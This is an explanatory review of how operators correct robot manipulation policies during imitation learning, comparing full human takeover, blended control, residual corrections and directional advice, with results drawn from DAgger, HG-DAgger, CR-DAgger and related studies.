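# Residual and blended corrections versus full takeover when robots learn from operators

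## Why operators correct robots, and the main ways of doing it

Robots that handle objects often learn tasks from people. An operator steers the robot through a task by remote control (teleoperation) while the system records the camera images and the operator's commands. A neural network then learns to produce the commands from the images. The trained network is called a policy, and the simplest way to train one is behaviour cloning, which adjusts the network until its output matches what the operator did at each recorded moment.

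A policy made this way can do most of a task well and still fail at one small part. For example, a robot picking up a cup might cross the table and open its gripper, then descend two centimetres to the right of the cup. An operator who sees the miss coming could take full control, nudge the arm, share control with the policy, or just signal "further left". Each choice places a different burden on the operator and produces different data for the next round of training.

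### How a small error becomes a large one

The demonstrations contain many pictures of a gripper above a cup but few of a gripper beside one, because competent operators rarely put it there. So a policy that drifts to the right reaches an out-of-distribution state, meaning one unlike those in its training data. Its next command is then less reliable and may move the arm further off course. This is an example of what statisticians call covariate shift, where the inputs a model receives in use differ from those it was trained on. A robot policy causes its own shift, since each action determines what the camera shows next.

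*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows how badly errors can compound in behaviour cloning. Suppose a policy picks the wrong action with probability ε in the states an expert visits, and the task lasts T steps. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the expected total would be Tε. The bound for behaviour cloning is T²ε, because one early mistake can leave the robot in unfamiliar states for all the remaining steps. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the expected number of mistakes rises from 0.1 to as many as 10. This is a worst case, and errors compound less in many tasks. They can compound even faster in continuous motion. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes systems in which errors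 grow exponentially, depending on how strongly the system reacts to small disturbances.

More demonstrations of the same kind may not help. Ross and colleagues trained a program to drive in the racing game Super Tux Kart, using a human expert's steering as the training data. Extra expert laps did not make the program fall off the track less often, because the laps were nearly all alike and did not show how to recover. In Super Mario Bros., the learned player kept getting stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching them, so the data had no examples of getting unstuck.

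Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), gathers the missing examples by letting the learner make its mistakes:

1. Train a first policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run that policy and record the states it visits, bad ones included.
3. Have the expert label each of those states with the action the expert would take there.
4. Add the labelled states to all the earlier data, retrain, and go back to step 2.

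For the cup, step 2 yields images of a gripper hanging too far to the right, and step 3 labels them with the command "move left". The kart driver stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds. In theory, too, the penalty now grows only in proportion to T, as uTε. Here ε is the error rate in the states the learner itself visits, and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the penalty if the expert handles everything afterwards. For a robot, u is small when the expert can easily correct the error, as with a gripper two centimetres off. But if the gripper knocks the cup to the floor, u may be as large as the whole remaining task, and the guarantee is then not much better than the one for behaviour cloning.

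Step 3 is awkward for people, who tend to give worse labels when their commands do not move the robot, as Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argued in *HG-DAgger*. Robot systems therefore often have the operator correct the motion as it happens.

Corrections also beat extra demonstrations on physical robots. *I3L* (Ai, Luey and colleagues, 2026) started from policies that completed eight manipulation tasks 25.6 percent of the time on average. A hundred more demonstrations per task raised the average to 58.3 percent, while a hundred episodes in which an operator took over when the policy went wrong raised it to 93.9 percent. Corrections led by at least 20 percentage points on every task. They were collected in four rounds with retraining in between, but on the two simulated tasks, this added only 3.6 and 10 points over collecting all 100 corrections in a single batch. Most of the gain seems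 to come from which situations the data cover. Each physical result rests on 25 runs, so the figures for single tasks are rough.

### What robot policies produce today

Current policies usually predict an action chunk, a short sequence of future commands computed from a single observation. The robot carries out all or part of the chunk before the policy uses a fresh image. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) report in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* that nearly every large robot-training effort since 2023 works this way, and they find that chunks reduce compounding error. However, by the time an operator notices the gripper coming down in the wrong place, the robot may already hold the commands for the next stretch of the descent. For example, the base policy that Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025) used in *Compliant Residual DAgger*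 runs once per second and outputs 32 positions spaced a tenth of a second apart.

A diffusion policy produces its chunk by starting from random numbers and removing the noise in steps, guided by the camera images. It can represent several good ways of doing a task, where a simpler network might average them into a bad one. To build a vision-language-action model (VLA), developers take a large model pretrained on images and text from the web and fine-tune it to turn camera images and a written instruction into motion commands. Most recent VLAs have 3 to 7 billion parameters, according to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026).

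Even large models still struggle in unfamiliar states. Kadam and Parsa describe tests on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks on which two VLAs, OpenVLA and π0, succeed more than 90 percent of the time. When testers moved the objects slightly from their training positions, both models' success rates fell to zero. A newer model, π0.5, did better but succeeded only 38 percent of the time on one group of tasks.

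### Four ways to correct the descent

At any instant there are two candidate commands, the operator's and the policy's. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, gave the standard way of writing their combination:

executed action = (1 − α) × human command + α × policy command

The arbitration weight α is the policy's share of control. At α = 1 the robot is fully autonomous, and at α = 0 the operator teleoperates it. Suppose the policy commands the gripper to move straight down at two centimetres per second, but the cup is two centimetres to the left.

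**Full takeover** sets α to 0 while the operator intervenes. The policy's command no longer reaches the motors, so the operator has to supply the whole motion: the shift to the left, then the rest of the descent, and also the grasp if the policy has not regained control by then. If the operator only pushes left, the gripper stops descending.

**Blending** keeps α between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5 on every axis and the operator pushes left at two centimetres per second, the gripper moves left at one centimetre per second and down at the same speed. It takes two seconds to line up with the cup. Because the arm responds at half strength, the operator will probably push harder. Practical systems vary α from moment to moment, for instance with the policy's uncertainty.

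A **residual correction** follows a different formula, because neither command loses any weight:

executed action = policy command + human command

The same push now moves the gripper left at two centimetres per second while the descent continues at full speed. The gripper lines up after one second, and the operator has supplied only the missing leftward motion. In Xu and colleagues' system, the operator makes corrections by pressing on a handle near the gripper while the policy keeps running, and can feel through the handle where the policy is moving the arm.

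The two formulas are closer than they look. A little algebra turns the blend into

policy command + (1 − α) × (human command − policy command)

so a blend, too, is the policy's motion plus an adjustment. The practical difference lies in what the operator enters. In a blend it is a complete command, and an input of zero means "stop": with α at 0.5 it would halve the speed of the descent. In a residual correction the input is an offset, and zero means "carry on". (Blending systems can avoid the first effect by blending only while the operator is actively pushing.) The literature does not always keep the two apart. *Hand-in-the-Loop* (2026), a system for robots with dexterous hands, adds the operator's arm velocity to the policy's, and Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BlenDAgger*, classify this as blending with a fixed weight. By the formulas above it is a residual correction.

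**Directional advice** asks for the least. The operator presses a key for "left" and gives no distance or speed. In the version that Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues (2018) describe in *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks*, each dimension of the action receives a signal h of −1, 0 or +1, and the software builds a training label from it:

label = executed action + h × e

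where e is a step size fixed in advance. The robot has already executed the action by the time the advice arrives, so the advice leaves that action as it was. The gripper keeps descending. The software does update the policy immediately, and the next few commands may start to bend left, but perhaps too late for this cup. Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2025), in *From Action Labels to Sets*, define the signal more generally as an arrow of length one in the space of possible actions. They also point out a weakness of the label: it marks an improvement on what the policy did at the time, and once the policy has improved, an old label can pull it back towards a worse action.

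### Credit and cost

One question in comparing these modes is how much of the recorded behavior the learner can attribute to the operator. The simplest approach is to train on the executed action, which a robot's log normally contains. This is reasonable after a takeover, because the executed action was the operator's own. It is less clear what to train on after a blend. If the operator pushes left while the policy commands down, the robot moves along a diagonal that neither commanded, and the policy could learn the diagonal, the push, or something computed from both. Learning anything other than the diagonal requires recording more than the executed action. Ai and colleagues store both the executed command and the policy's proposed command at every step, so even during a takeover the log shows what the policy would have done.

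The other question is how much time, physical input and attention each mode requires of the operator, and how heavy the workload feels. Reducing these demands can make credit harder to assign. A key press takes little effort but contains no information about the two centimetres, while a takeover contains all of it but requires the operator to control the arm.

It also matters whose performance a study measures. Dragan and Srinivasa developed blending to help a person who keeps operating the robot, such as someone using an assistive arm, so the test is how well the human and robot do together. Smith and colleagues used the same formula to collect data for a policy that will later run alone. A correction that keeps the robot from missing one cup succeeds by the first measure, even if the retrained policy misses the next cup by the same distance.

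### How the correction is collected and what learns from it

The word "residual" is applied to both corrections and policies, which causes confusion. An operator makes a residual correction, while a residual policy is a separate small network that learns what to add to the output of a base policy whose weights stay frozen. Either can be used without the other. Xu and colleagues train a residual policy on the corrections operators make through the handle, but they also use corrections to retrain or fine-tune the base policy for comparison. Smith and colleagues collect blended corrections and use them to fine-tune a diffusion policy without adding a network.

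Ai and colleagues provide the clearest case for separating how corrections are collected from how the robot learns from them, because they collected only takeovers and varied the learner. With 100 episodes collected against the fixed base policy, retraining the whole policy on the demonstrations and corrections gave 80.0 percent success on a simulated fridge task and 89.2 percent on a fruit-picking task. A residual policy reached 21.6 and 45.2 percent, below the 39.6 and 53.2 percent that the base policies achieved without corrections. The group suggests that some takeovers required larger additions than the small network could learn. The experiment shows that one residual policy learned poorly from takeovers, but it does not test residual corrections, because no operator gave any.

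A robot can learn from a correction without copying it. *When, Where, and What to Correct* (Singh, 2026) proposes a method in which the operator's interventions determine when a residual policy should become active and in which directions it should search. The policy then learns the adjustment by trial and error against a task reward. If the operator moves the gripper two centimetres to the left, for example, the policy searches in that direction but may arrive at a different correction.

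## Full takeover

Xu and colleagues count full takeover among the two most common ways of collecting corrections. They and other researchers developing newer methods use it as the baseline they try to outperform.

### One takeover from start to finish

The hardware that Ai and colleagues built makes the steps easy to follow. The operator works with leader arms, which are small motorised copies of the robot's own arms. On their two-armed mobile robot, correcting the descent towards the cup would go like this:

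1. The operator watches. While the policy runs, the leader arms' motors follow the policy's joint commands, so the leaders move along with the robot.
2. The operator takes hold of a leader's grip. A touch sensor in the grip detects the hand and triggers the takeover, with no button to press.
3. The operator moves the robot alone. The leader motors now do little more than support the leaders' weight, and the robot follows wherever the operator guides them. Touching either grip transfers both arms, both grippers, the torso and the wheeled base, even if only one gripper is off course.
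4. The operator lets go. They keep control for another 0.3 seconds, so that a brief loss of contact does not restart the policy by accident. The policy then plans afresh from the gripper's new position.
5. The system stores the segment as human data. It labels every frame as part of an original demonstration, an active takeover, the half second before a takeover, or autonomous execution. Training uses the demonstrations and the takeovers and leaves out the rest.

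Leaving the robot's autonomous motion out of the training data can make a large difference. Ai and colleagues also trained policies on everything they had recorded, including that motion. After four rounds on the simulated fruit-picking task, the policy trained on everything succeeded 10.8 percent of the time, while the one trained only on demonstrations and takeovers succeeded 92.8 percent of the time. The autonomous motion includes the drift that made each takeover necessary, and a policy that imitates it learns to drift. On the simulated fridge task, however, the two policies were almost level, at 88.0 and 90.0 percent. In both tasks a person chose when to step in, but a planning program produced the corrective motion.

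### The case for undivided control

The rule of keeping only the human's segments comes from HG-DAgger, short for human-gated DAgger. Kelly and colleagues wrote the scheme as a gate:

executed action = g × human command + (1 − g) × policy command

The gate g is 0 while the robot is in the "permitted set" (the states the expert considers safe) and 1 everywhere else. The arbitration weight is α = 1 − g, so it is always 0 or 1. Nobody has to write down the permitted set, because the expert applies it by deciding when to take control. Whenever g is 1, the system stores the policy's sensor readings paired with the human's commands.

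DAgger used a random gate instead. At each time step, it executed the expert's command with probability β and the policy's command otherwise. The expert gave commands throughout, whether or not they were executed, and none were executed when β was 0.

Kelly and colleagues argued that people cannot give good commands under these conditions, because they steer by feeling how the machine responds. If a car's steering wheel worked on only half of the time steps, chosen at random, the car would respond weakly or late, as if the steering had a lag. The driver would turn harder, and the system would record that exaggerated turn as the correct action. Over time, drivers may also adapt to the strange response, and the policy then learns habits they would not have in a normal car. The group described a similar problem in aviation, where pilots who sense that they have lost some authority over the aircraft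 tend to overcorrect, so that pilot and control system work against each other. Even when two controllers are each stable alone, switching between them in the wrong way can make the system unstable.

In 2018, Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a driving task in which a car had to weave between stationary cars about 30 metres apart on a two-lane road. Each method started from the same 10,000 labelled steps of human driving and collected up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or behaviour cloning. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, as β fell and the policy controlled the car for a larger share of the time. Kelly and colleagues suspected that perceived lag had begun to degrade the labels, but they did not measure label quality, and giving a half-trained policy more control could have caused the instability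 in other ways.

They also tested the policies on a real car with simulated obstacles. The behaviour cloning policy left the road six times and collided once, the DAgger policy left the road once and collided once, and the HG-DAgger policy did neither. The first two policies drove only about a kilometre each, which the group warned was too little for firm statistical conclusions.

The experiment compared full operator control with one way of sharing control, which randomly gave it to the operator or the policy at every step. Blending also weakens the operator's input, so it raises a similar concern, while a residual correction leaves the input at full strength. Kelly and colleagues tested neither method, so their results don't establish whether people correct a robot less well while the policy keeps running.

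### Stepping in at the right time

A takeover only helps if the operator notices the problem early enough. Kelly and colleagues acknowledged that their method does not suit settings where the expert cannot quickly recognise danger and react to it. Suppose the gripper is descending at two centimetres per second, and the operator needs a second and a half to see that it will miss and take the controls. If the gripper hits the cup's rim during those three centimetres of descent, the recording begins with a tipping cup and contains no example of the sideways shift that would have prevented the collision.

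Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training*, deal with operators' late reactions by rewinding the robot. Their system, which has two arms with 20-joint hands, stores the robot's positions from the last five seconds. When operators see a failure coming, they choose a point in those five seconds, the robot moves back to it, and the correction starts from there. This works only if the objects can go back too. In one of the group's five tasks, the robot turns a marker pen around between its fingers. The marker does not go back when the hand does, so the group used no takeovers for that task and improved the policy by trial and error instead.

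Papers differ on who should decide when the operator takes over. *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training* (2025) leaves the decision to the operator, arguing that a policy is only as good as its demonstrations. It also suggests that a measure of how unfamiliar the current camera images are could help the operator decide. In *TimelyDAgger* (2026), software requests the takeover after comparing the policy's internal features with those from familiar situations. After each completed takeover, the software adjusts the threshold for the next request. This aims to produce more useful training data as well as prevent failures.

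The timing of takeovers can also help identify where a policy is unsafe. In HG-DAgger, the policy consists of several networks, and the system logs how much they disagree whenever the driver takes over. Kelly and colleagues averaged the disagreement over the last quarter of the takeovers and treated states above that threshold as dangerous. In simulation, the trained policy had about twelve times as many collisions per metre when it started from states above the threshold as from states below it.

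### What goes wrong at the switch

When the operator takes control, their hand is rarely in the same pose as the robot's. Suppose the robot is holding a cup while the operator, who has only been watching, has an open hand in a sensor glove. If the teleoperation system copies the operator's finger positions directly, the robot will open its hand and drop the cup. This is a handover discontinuity, a jump in command or force when control switches. Such jumps also affect the training data. *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control* (2026) notes that interventions often cause abrupt changes of state, which take the recorded motion far from anything the policy would encounter on its own.

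Even if nothing falls, the mismatch can spoil the start of the recording. Zhu and colleagues point out that the operator may spend the first moments aligning their hand with the robot's. The system stores this as a correction, although it has nothing to do with the policy's mistake. A policy trained on it could learn to rearrange its fingers when nothing is wrong with its grasp.

Ai and colleagues reduce the mismatch mechanically. Their leader arms are already in the pose the policy has commanded when the operator takes hold of them. Zhu and colleagues display the operator's hand pose next to the robot's so that the operator can match it before taking over. Their software then blends the robot hand's last command into the operator's live command over two seconds. Half a second in, the blend is three quarters old command and one quarter new. During this transition, the system stores the operator's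 live command as the training label, although the robot is executing the blend.

Ai and colleagues also use a two-second transition on their mobile robot, so a full takeover can begin as a short blend. This makes the transition smoother but delays full control. One second after the operator touches the grip, the policy's command still has half the weight, which is a problem if the policy is driving the gripper into something. On their single-arm setup, the operator's command takes effect immediately.

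When an operator takes over, the robot can lose contact force even if it barely moves. Many robot hands follow position commands, and they grip an object when the commanded fingertip positions are slightly inside it. The fingers can't reach those positions, so the motors keep pressing against the surface. If the new command places the fingertips exactly at the surface, the hand barely moves but no longer grips. The policy's contact force also disappears in the takeover baseline that Xu and colleagues built for comparison with their own method. When the correction starts, the software clears the policy's queued commands and sets the arm's stiffness to zero, so any force on the object has to come from the operator.

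The operator can also no longer see what the policy would do next. The leader arms show where the policy is taking the robot until the operator touches them, and after that they show only where the operator's hands are. The system still logs the policy's proposals, but the operator has to guess when the policy can finish the job, and let go to find out.

Control returns to the policy at release, which can also cause a jump. If the policy still had part of an old action chunk to execute, it would move the gripper straight back to the right of the cup. On the single-arm setup, the software therefore discards pending plans at both takeover and release, and the robot holds still until a new plan is ready.

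### Starting from the robot's grasp

The more joints a robot has, the less likely the operator's pose is to match the robot's. In *Hand-in-the-Loop* (May 2026), Li, Huang and colleagues worked with two arms and two dexterous hands with 56 degrees of freedom (joint motions to control) in total. They addressed the mismatch by changing how the system interprets the operator's fingers.

Any system of this kind needs retargeting, which translates a human hand pose into commands for a robot hand of different proportions. The usual method is absolute: the robot's hand copies the pose of the operator's hand. Li and colleagues use a relative method that copies only what has changed since the takeover began:

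target fingertip position = robot's fingertip position at takeover + movement of the operator's fingertip since takeover

The system measures all positions from the wrist. At the instant of takeover the operator's fingertips have not yet moved, so the second term is zero and the robot's hand stays as it is. An operator with an open hand can therefore take over from a robot holding a drill, and the robot will keep holding it. When the operator then brings thumb and forefinger together, the robot's close by a corresponding amount. An optimisation program computes the joint angles to follow the targets, preserve precise pinch grips, avoid unsafe hand shapes and keep the motion smooth.

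For the arms, the system turns the movement of the operator's virtual-reality controller into a wrist velocity, smooths it, and adds it to the arm motion the policy is commanding. When the operator stops moving, the added velocity fades to zero, so no offset remains and the operator does not have to return to a neutral position to cancel the correction.

Li and colleagues write the executed action as α × policy command + β × human command, where the weights need not sum to 1. Setting α to zero gives a full takeover. In what they call copilot mode, the policy keeps control and the operator adds motion as a residual correction.

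The jump at the switch is the size of the change in the hand command from one control step to the next. To measure it, operators first gave the robot a stable grasp, then let the policy run and took over three times per trial, with 30 trials for each combination of method and task. On a task with a bread clip, where the robot's open hand makes the mismatch large, direct switching produced an average jump of 0.0438. The relative method cut this by 99.8 percent, to 0.000068. On a task with an electric drill, the relative method cut the jump by 99.0 percent, from 0.0275 to 0.000265. Direct switching often made the robot drop the tool or release the drill's trigger, while the relative method kept the grasp stable in nearly all trials.

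A command defined as "no change so far" can hardly start with a jump, which makes the 99.8 percent figure less surprising. Even a simpler relative method, which adds up changes in joint angles without considering the fingertips, reduced the bread-clip jump by 86 percent. Avoiding the jump while still letting the operator do delicate work afterwards is harder. Li and colleagues tested the delicate work separately, with two operators who were already in control when each trial began. One task was to pick up and place small parts, and the other was to pick up a drill and press its trigger.

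| Hand control | Parts: mean time | Parts: retries | Parts: resets | Drill: mean time | Drill: trigger pressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct (absolute) teleoperation | 52.9 s | 8 | 21 | 15.5 s | 10 of 10 |
| Changes in joint angle | 56.7 s | 9 | 23 | 17.3 s | 8 of 10 |
| Step-by-step fingertip movements | 68.0 s | 14 | 31 | 19.4 s | 7 of 10 |
| Relative retargeting | 42.8 s | 1 | 17 | 14.4 s | 8 of 10 |

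The retries and resets are totals over ten trials, five per operator. A reset means an operator ran out of room to move, disengaged, and repositioned their hand.

On the parts task, relative retargeting was 19.1 percent faster than direct teleoperation and needed one retry instead of eight, which Li and colleagues report as an 87.5 percent reduction in grasp failures. Most of the time saved came from the second operator, whose average fell from 61.9 to 45.6 seconds, while the first operator's fell from 43.9 to 40.0. The simpler relative methods were slower than direct teleoperation on both tasks because their errors build up during fast movements and lead to awkward grasps. Direct teleoperation was also best at pressing the drill trigger. Li and colleagues explain that the relative method maps fine finger movements slightly differently, and the operators had no sense of touch to help them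 adapt.

All these results concern a person operating a robot. They do not show whether the corrections make better training data.

### One hour of shared control against one hour of takeovers

For that question, Li and colleagues started with a policy fine-tuned on 20 hours of teleoperation, divided evenly among three two-handed tasks: taking an assembly apart with an electric drill, unscrewing one by hand, and picking and placing small parts. Operators watched the policy run and stepped in when they judged it necessary, in some sessions with full takeover and in others in copilot mode. The group then compared five policies:

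- the original policy
- the original policy after further training on the same 20 hours
- one trained with an extra hour of ordinary teleoperation
- one trained with an extra hour of full-takeover runs
- one trained with an extra hour of copilot runs

The three new datasets were mixed with the old data in the same proportion, and the training schedule was identical. Each policy's score was its average over ten runs, with partial credit for completing some stages of a task.

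Adding more teleoperation data, whether old or new, barely helped. Both kinds of intervention data did better, and the copilot policy generally scored highest. The study's headline 19 percent improvement is that of policies trained on intervention data over policies trained on ordinary teleoperation, not of shared control over takeover.

That advantage is much less certain. Suppose a policy's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, typically varies by 0.3 from run to run. The average of ten runs is then uncertain by about 0.1, and the difference between two such averages by about 0.13, so a modest lead could easily be luck.

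The experiment also does not show what would cause any difference. Li and colleagues suggest that copilot data stays closer to what the policy does on its own, because the policy remains the main controller and the operator only adds local corrections. They also mention that takeovers can involve larger deviations when control changes hands. If the jump at the switch is the cause, a smoother takeover would remove the disadvantage, but it would not help if the cause is that the human's motion is unlike the policy's.

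The comparison is also harder to interpret because the group kept entire runs for both modes, including the parts where the policy acted alone, whereas HG-DAgger keeps only the human's segments. Ai and colleagues' fruit-picking result shows how much worse a policy can become when it also learns from the autonomous parts. Copilot runs contain autonomous parts too, so it is hard to predict which mode this hurts more. But the group's result applies to takeover runs stored whole, and a takeover dataset filtered as in HG-DAgger might have done better.

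### When the operator still has to take over

A residual correction, which is added to the policy's motion, works well when the policy is nearly right. But if the policy is moving right at ten centimetres per second towards the wrong cup, and the correct cup is on the left, the operator has to push left at ten centimetres per second just to stop the arm, and at twenty to move it towards the correct cup at the original speed. If the policy then changes course, the same push sends the arm somewhere else. A full takeover removes the policy's command, so the operator can just move the arm to the correct cup. Li and colleagues retain full takeover for recovering from severe failures.

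Some corrections also require moving more than the robot's arm. Ai and colleagues recorded which parts of the robot operators moved during takeovers on four household tasks, and the wheeled base accounted for 34.2 percent of the activity on average. Often the robot was standing in the wrong place or needed to reposition itself, which a small adjustment to the gripper could not fix.

Current systems use takeovers in repeated rounds. In Ai and colleagues' study, takeovers per episode fell by 63.4 percent and time spent in takeover fell by 72.0 percent between the first and last of four rounds, averaged over eight tasks. The remaining takeovers clustered around the hardest steps. In a task that involved packing books into a basket, for example, operators rarely had to help with the books by the fourth round but still often helped lift the basket, which takes both grippers. Operators still have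 to watch every episode from start to finish, and the group did not measure that time.

In Zhu and colleagues' version of takeover, the operator who steps in finishes the task, so each takeover also yields a demonstration of everything that comes after the mistake. However, the operator does more of the work, and the group can't see whether the policy could have continued after a small correction. After this stage, the robot succeeded in 20 of 20 trials at picking up a marker, at removing its cap and at writing with it. It reached that level at passing the marker from one hand to the other only after the group added a stage of trial-and-error learning. Zhu and colleagues describe a related combination in π*0.6, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence that is trained on demonstrations, the robot's autonomous attempts and human interventions.

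## Corrections added to a running policy

A robot can stand a book up on a shelf by sliding a fork-shaped tool under it, rotating it upright, and pressing it against the shelf wall until it stays up by itself. Xu and colleagues at Stanford trained a base policy on 150 demonstrations of this task, and it succeeded 40 percent of the time. Its two common failures were bringing the fork in too high, so that it missed the gap under the book, and withdrawing the fork before the book was steady.

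In Compliant Residual DAgger (CR-DAgger), the policy keeps moving the arm while the operator changes only what is wrong, for example by pressing the fork down as it approaches the book. In a takeover, the operator would have to perform the rest of the book flip to fix that one part.

### One push through the controller

Most industrial arms hardly move when someone pushes them, because their controllers hold them firmly to the commanded position. Xu and colleagues use an admittance controller, which is a controller that yields to force. It measures the force acting on the arm and moves the arm in response. (An impedance controller produces similar behaviour the other way round: it measures how far the arm has strayed and adjusts the force of the motors.)

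The arm then behaves like a weight on a damped spring whose other end is fixed to the position the policy is commanding:

force = inertia × acceleration + damping × velocity + stiffness × offset

The offset is the distance between the arm's actual and commanded positions. When the arm is at rest, the first two terms are zero, so the offset is the force divided by the stiffness. The group set the stiffness to about 1000 newtons per metre, so a steady push of 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water, shifts the arm by about one centimetre.

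With the gripper that is descending two centimetres to the right of the cup, a correction would go like this:

1. Before anyone pushes, there is no outside force, and the arm follows the policy's path exactly.
2. The operator pushes the handle to the left with 10 newtons. The controller, which runs 500 times a second, lets the arm drift left until it is one centimetre off the path. The descent continues, because the policy's commands are still arriving.
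3. One centimetre is not enough, so the operator pushes harder. At 20 newtons, the gripper is above the cup.
4. About once a second, the policy plans again from new camera images, which now show a gripper above a cup. If the new path leads straight down from there, the operator can relax. If it still leads to the right, the arm will spring back as soon as they let go.

Here the operator's push sets how far the gripper is displaced, and the displacement lasts only as long as the push. In the earlier example of a residual correction, the push set the gripper's speed, so the gripper stayed where the push had taken it.

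The spring also lets the operator feel where the policy is heading. If they hold the arm still while the policy's commanded position moves on by a centimetre, the pull on their hand grows by 10 newtons.

The operator uses the handle's single button to mark when each correction starts and ends, which affects only the log. Control never switches between the policy and the operator, so there is no handover discontinuity. Each correction starts from zero force and grows as the operator pushes on the handle.

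The choice of stiffness is a compromise. At 200 newtons per metre, the same 10-newton push would move the arm five centimetres, making corrections easier. But the controller responds to contact with objects as well as to the operator, so 10 newtons of resistance from a book would also push the arm five centimetres off course.

Operators can also add to a policy's motion without touching the robot. In *FAWAM* (2026), a system for contact-heavy tasks such as peeling a cucumber, the operator uses a leader arm with force feedback to correct the rest of the current action chunk. The system stores the difference between the corrected command and the policy's original one. In *RFS* (2026), a method for training dexterous hands, operators use a SpaceMouse, a handheld controller that senses pushes and twists. They can intervene only when the robot's hand is within about 10 centimetres of the table,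 where most failures happened. Xu and colleagues argue for direct contact because remote devices lag and don't line up with the robot's movements, so operators need a moment to adjust before their corrections become accurate.

### Why the log needs the contact force

The system records the policy's original command, the operator's change to it, and the measured contact force. Recording only where the arm went would leave out part of what the operator did.

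Suppose the operator pushes the fork towards the shelf wall with 30 newtons, and the book, pinned against the wall, pushes back with 20. The remaining 10 newtons hold the arm one centimetre beyond the policy's commanded position. A policy that learned only this one-centimetre change would later command the new position, reach it, and stop with the fork touching the book but hardly pressing on it. Without the 20 newtons the operator supplied to pin the book, it may fall over.

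The group therefore trains its residual policy to output a change in position and a target contact force. The admittance controller receives both, so the robot can press on an object even though the base policy commands only positions.

### A small network that reacts quickly

The residual policy is small, with about two megabytes of trainable weights. It reuses the base policy's image-processing layers without changing them, and a separate set of layers processes the recent force measurements. The network predicts five steps at a time, which cover a tenth of a second. Each step consists of 15 numbers, nine for the change in the arm's position and orientation and six for the expected forces and torques.

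The residual policy also runs about 50 times a second, while the base policy runs about once. When the fork hits something unexpected, the base policy may take up to a second to respond, but the residual policy can adjust within a few hundredths of a second. Fast adjustment also matters in the group's second task, where the robot has to fit a thin belt around two pulleys. Its camera often can't show whether the belt is level with the slot in the larger pulley. After training, the robot would slide along the pulley until it found the slot whenever its finger touched the top.

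### Learning when to do nothing

Operators correct only a few moments of each run. A network trained on those moments alone has no examples of the rest of the task and may start adding motion where the base policy was doing well. Xu and colleagues found two ways to prevent this:

- **Labelling untouched stretches as zero.** The training data include the parts of each run in which the operator did not intervene, with "no change" as the target.
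- **Holding the handle throughout.** In 15 of the 50 correction runs, the operator never let go and marked the whole run as a correction, even when they were adding little or nothing.

The group used the first for book flipping and the second for the belt, and found that the first works better when the base policy is already fairly reliable. One likely reason is that a zero label can mean two different things. An operator who is holding the handle and adds nothing has probably judged the motion to be fine, while one who is only watching may not have noticed a problem yet.

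The group's tests of sampling fit this explanation. If the operator pushes for 5 seconds of a 100-second run, a network that always outputs zero is right 95 percent of the time, so training has to give the corrections extra weight. Xu and colleagues tried sampling some moments four times as often as others. Success was highest when those moments came just after a correction began, and it fell when they also included the moments just before. The operator is still noticing the error then, so those moments are labeled zero and train the network to leave the policy alone just as it goes wrong. Ai and colleagues also exclude the half second before each takeover from their training data.

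*FAWAM* also uses labels of zero and adds a gate, an output trained to indicate whether a correction is needed. Training penalizes errors in the size of the correction and errors in identifying whether the moment came from an intervention. Each training batch balances corrected and uncorrected moments, so the network can't do well by always predicting zero.

### What the corrections were worth

Xu and colleagues compared their method with two other ways of collecting data. In one, the operator watched the policy fail and then recorded fresh demonstrations from similar starting positions. In the other, the operator took over completely. For book flipping, they collected 50 correction episodes per method, using the same base policy each time, and used the data to update the policy in several ways. They tested each updated policy 20 times from the same set of starting positions, some with books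 the robot had not seen in training.

| Policy | Success at book flipping |
|---|---|
| Base policy | 40% |
| Fine-tuned on the new data only (average over collection methods) | 10% |
| Retrained on old and new data together (average over collection methods) | 38% |
| Residual policy without force | 35% |
| Force-aware residual policy, trained on takeovers | 55% |
| Force-aware residual policy, trained on pushes | 100% |

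The force-aware policy trained on pushes gained 60 points over the base policy and beat the same network trained on takeovers by 45 points. If those two policies were equally good, a gap that large would appear in only about one in a thousand such comparisons. But this calculation accounts only for chance in the 20 trials. Each policy came from one set of corrections, and another operator or training run might have produced a different gap.

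Whether the policy used force mattered as much as how the corrections were collected. The residual policy without force did no better than the base policy. Its success rate fell from 70 to 35 percent in the last stage, where the robot has to press the book against the wall, while the force-aware policy never failed at that stage. In this task, corrections made by pushing on a handle improved the policy only when it could also sense and reproduce the forces involved.

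The belt task gives a second estimate of how much force readings contribute. The base policy, trained on 405 demonstrations, succeeded in 15.6 percent of 32 trials. A version trained with force readings as an extra input and no human corrections succeeded in 43.8 percent, so the sensor alone added 28 points.

The published figures for the corrected belt policy are inconsistent. Xu and colleagues report a gain of 50 points over the base policy, which would put the corrected policy at about 66 percent. But they also report that it beat the best policy without force by 53 points. One such policy had reached about 34 percent through retraining, which would put the corrected policy at 87 percent or more. The lower figure probably comes from an earlier round of the experiment, since the group later repeated the belt task with 32 trials instead of 20. On either figure, the corrected policy beats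 the base policy with force input, by between 22 and 44 points.

An earlier version of the paper also reported that pushes outperformed takeovers by 30 points on the belt task. After repeating the task, the group reported this comparison only for book flipping. The newest version covers four tasks and reports an overall improvement of 64 percent over the base policies.

All of these figures are for policies running alone after training.

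### Are pushes better than takeovers?

The 45-point lead is the strongest evidence so far that added corrections make better training data than takeovers. Xu and colleagues attribute it to the fact that a push leaves the policy's motion intact, while a takeover starts with a jolt and may then move the robot in ways the policy never would. The policies trained on takeovers sometimes made large, noisy movements, such as pulling the fork back too early, which fits this account, though other explanations are possible.

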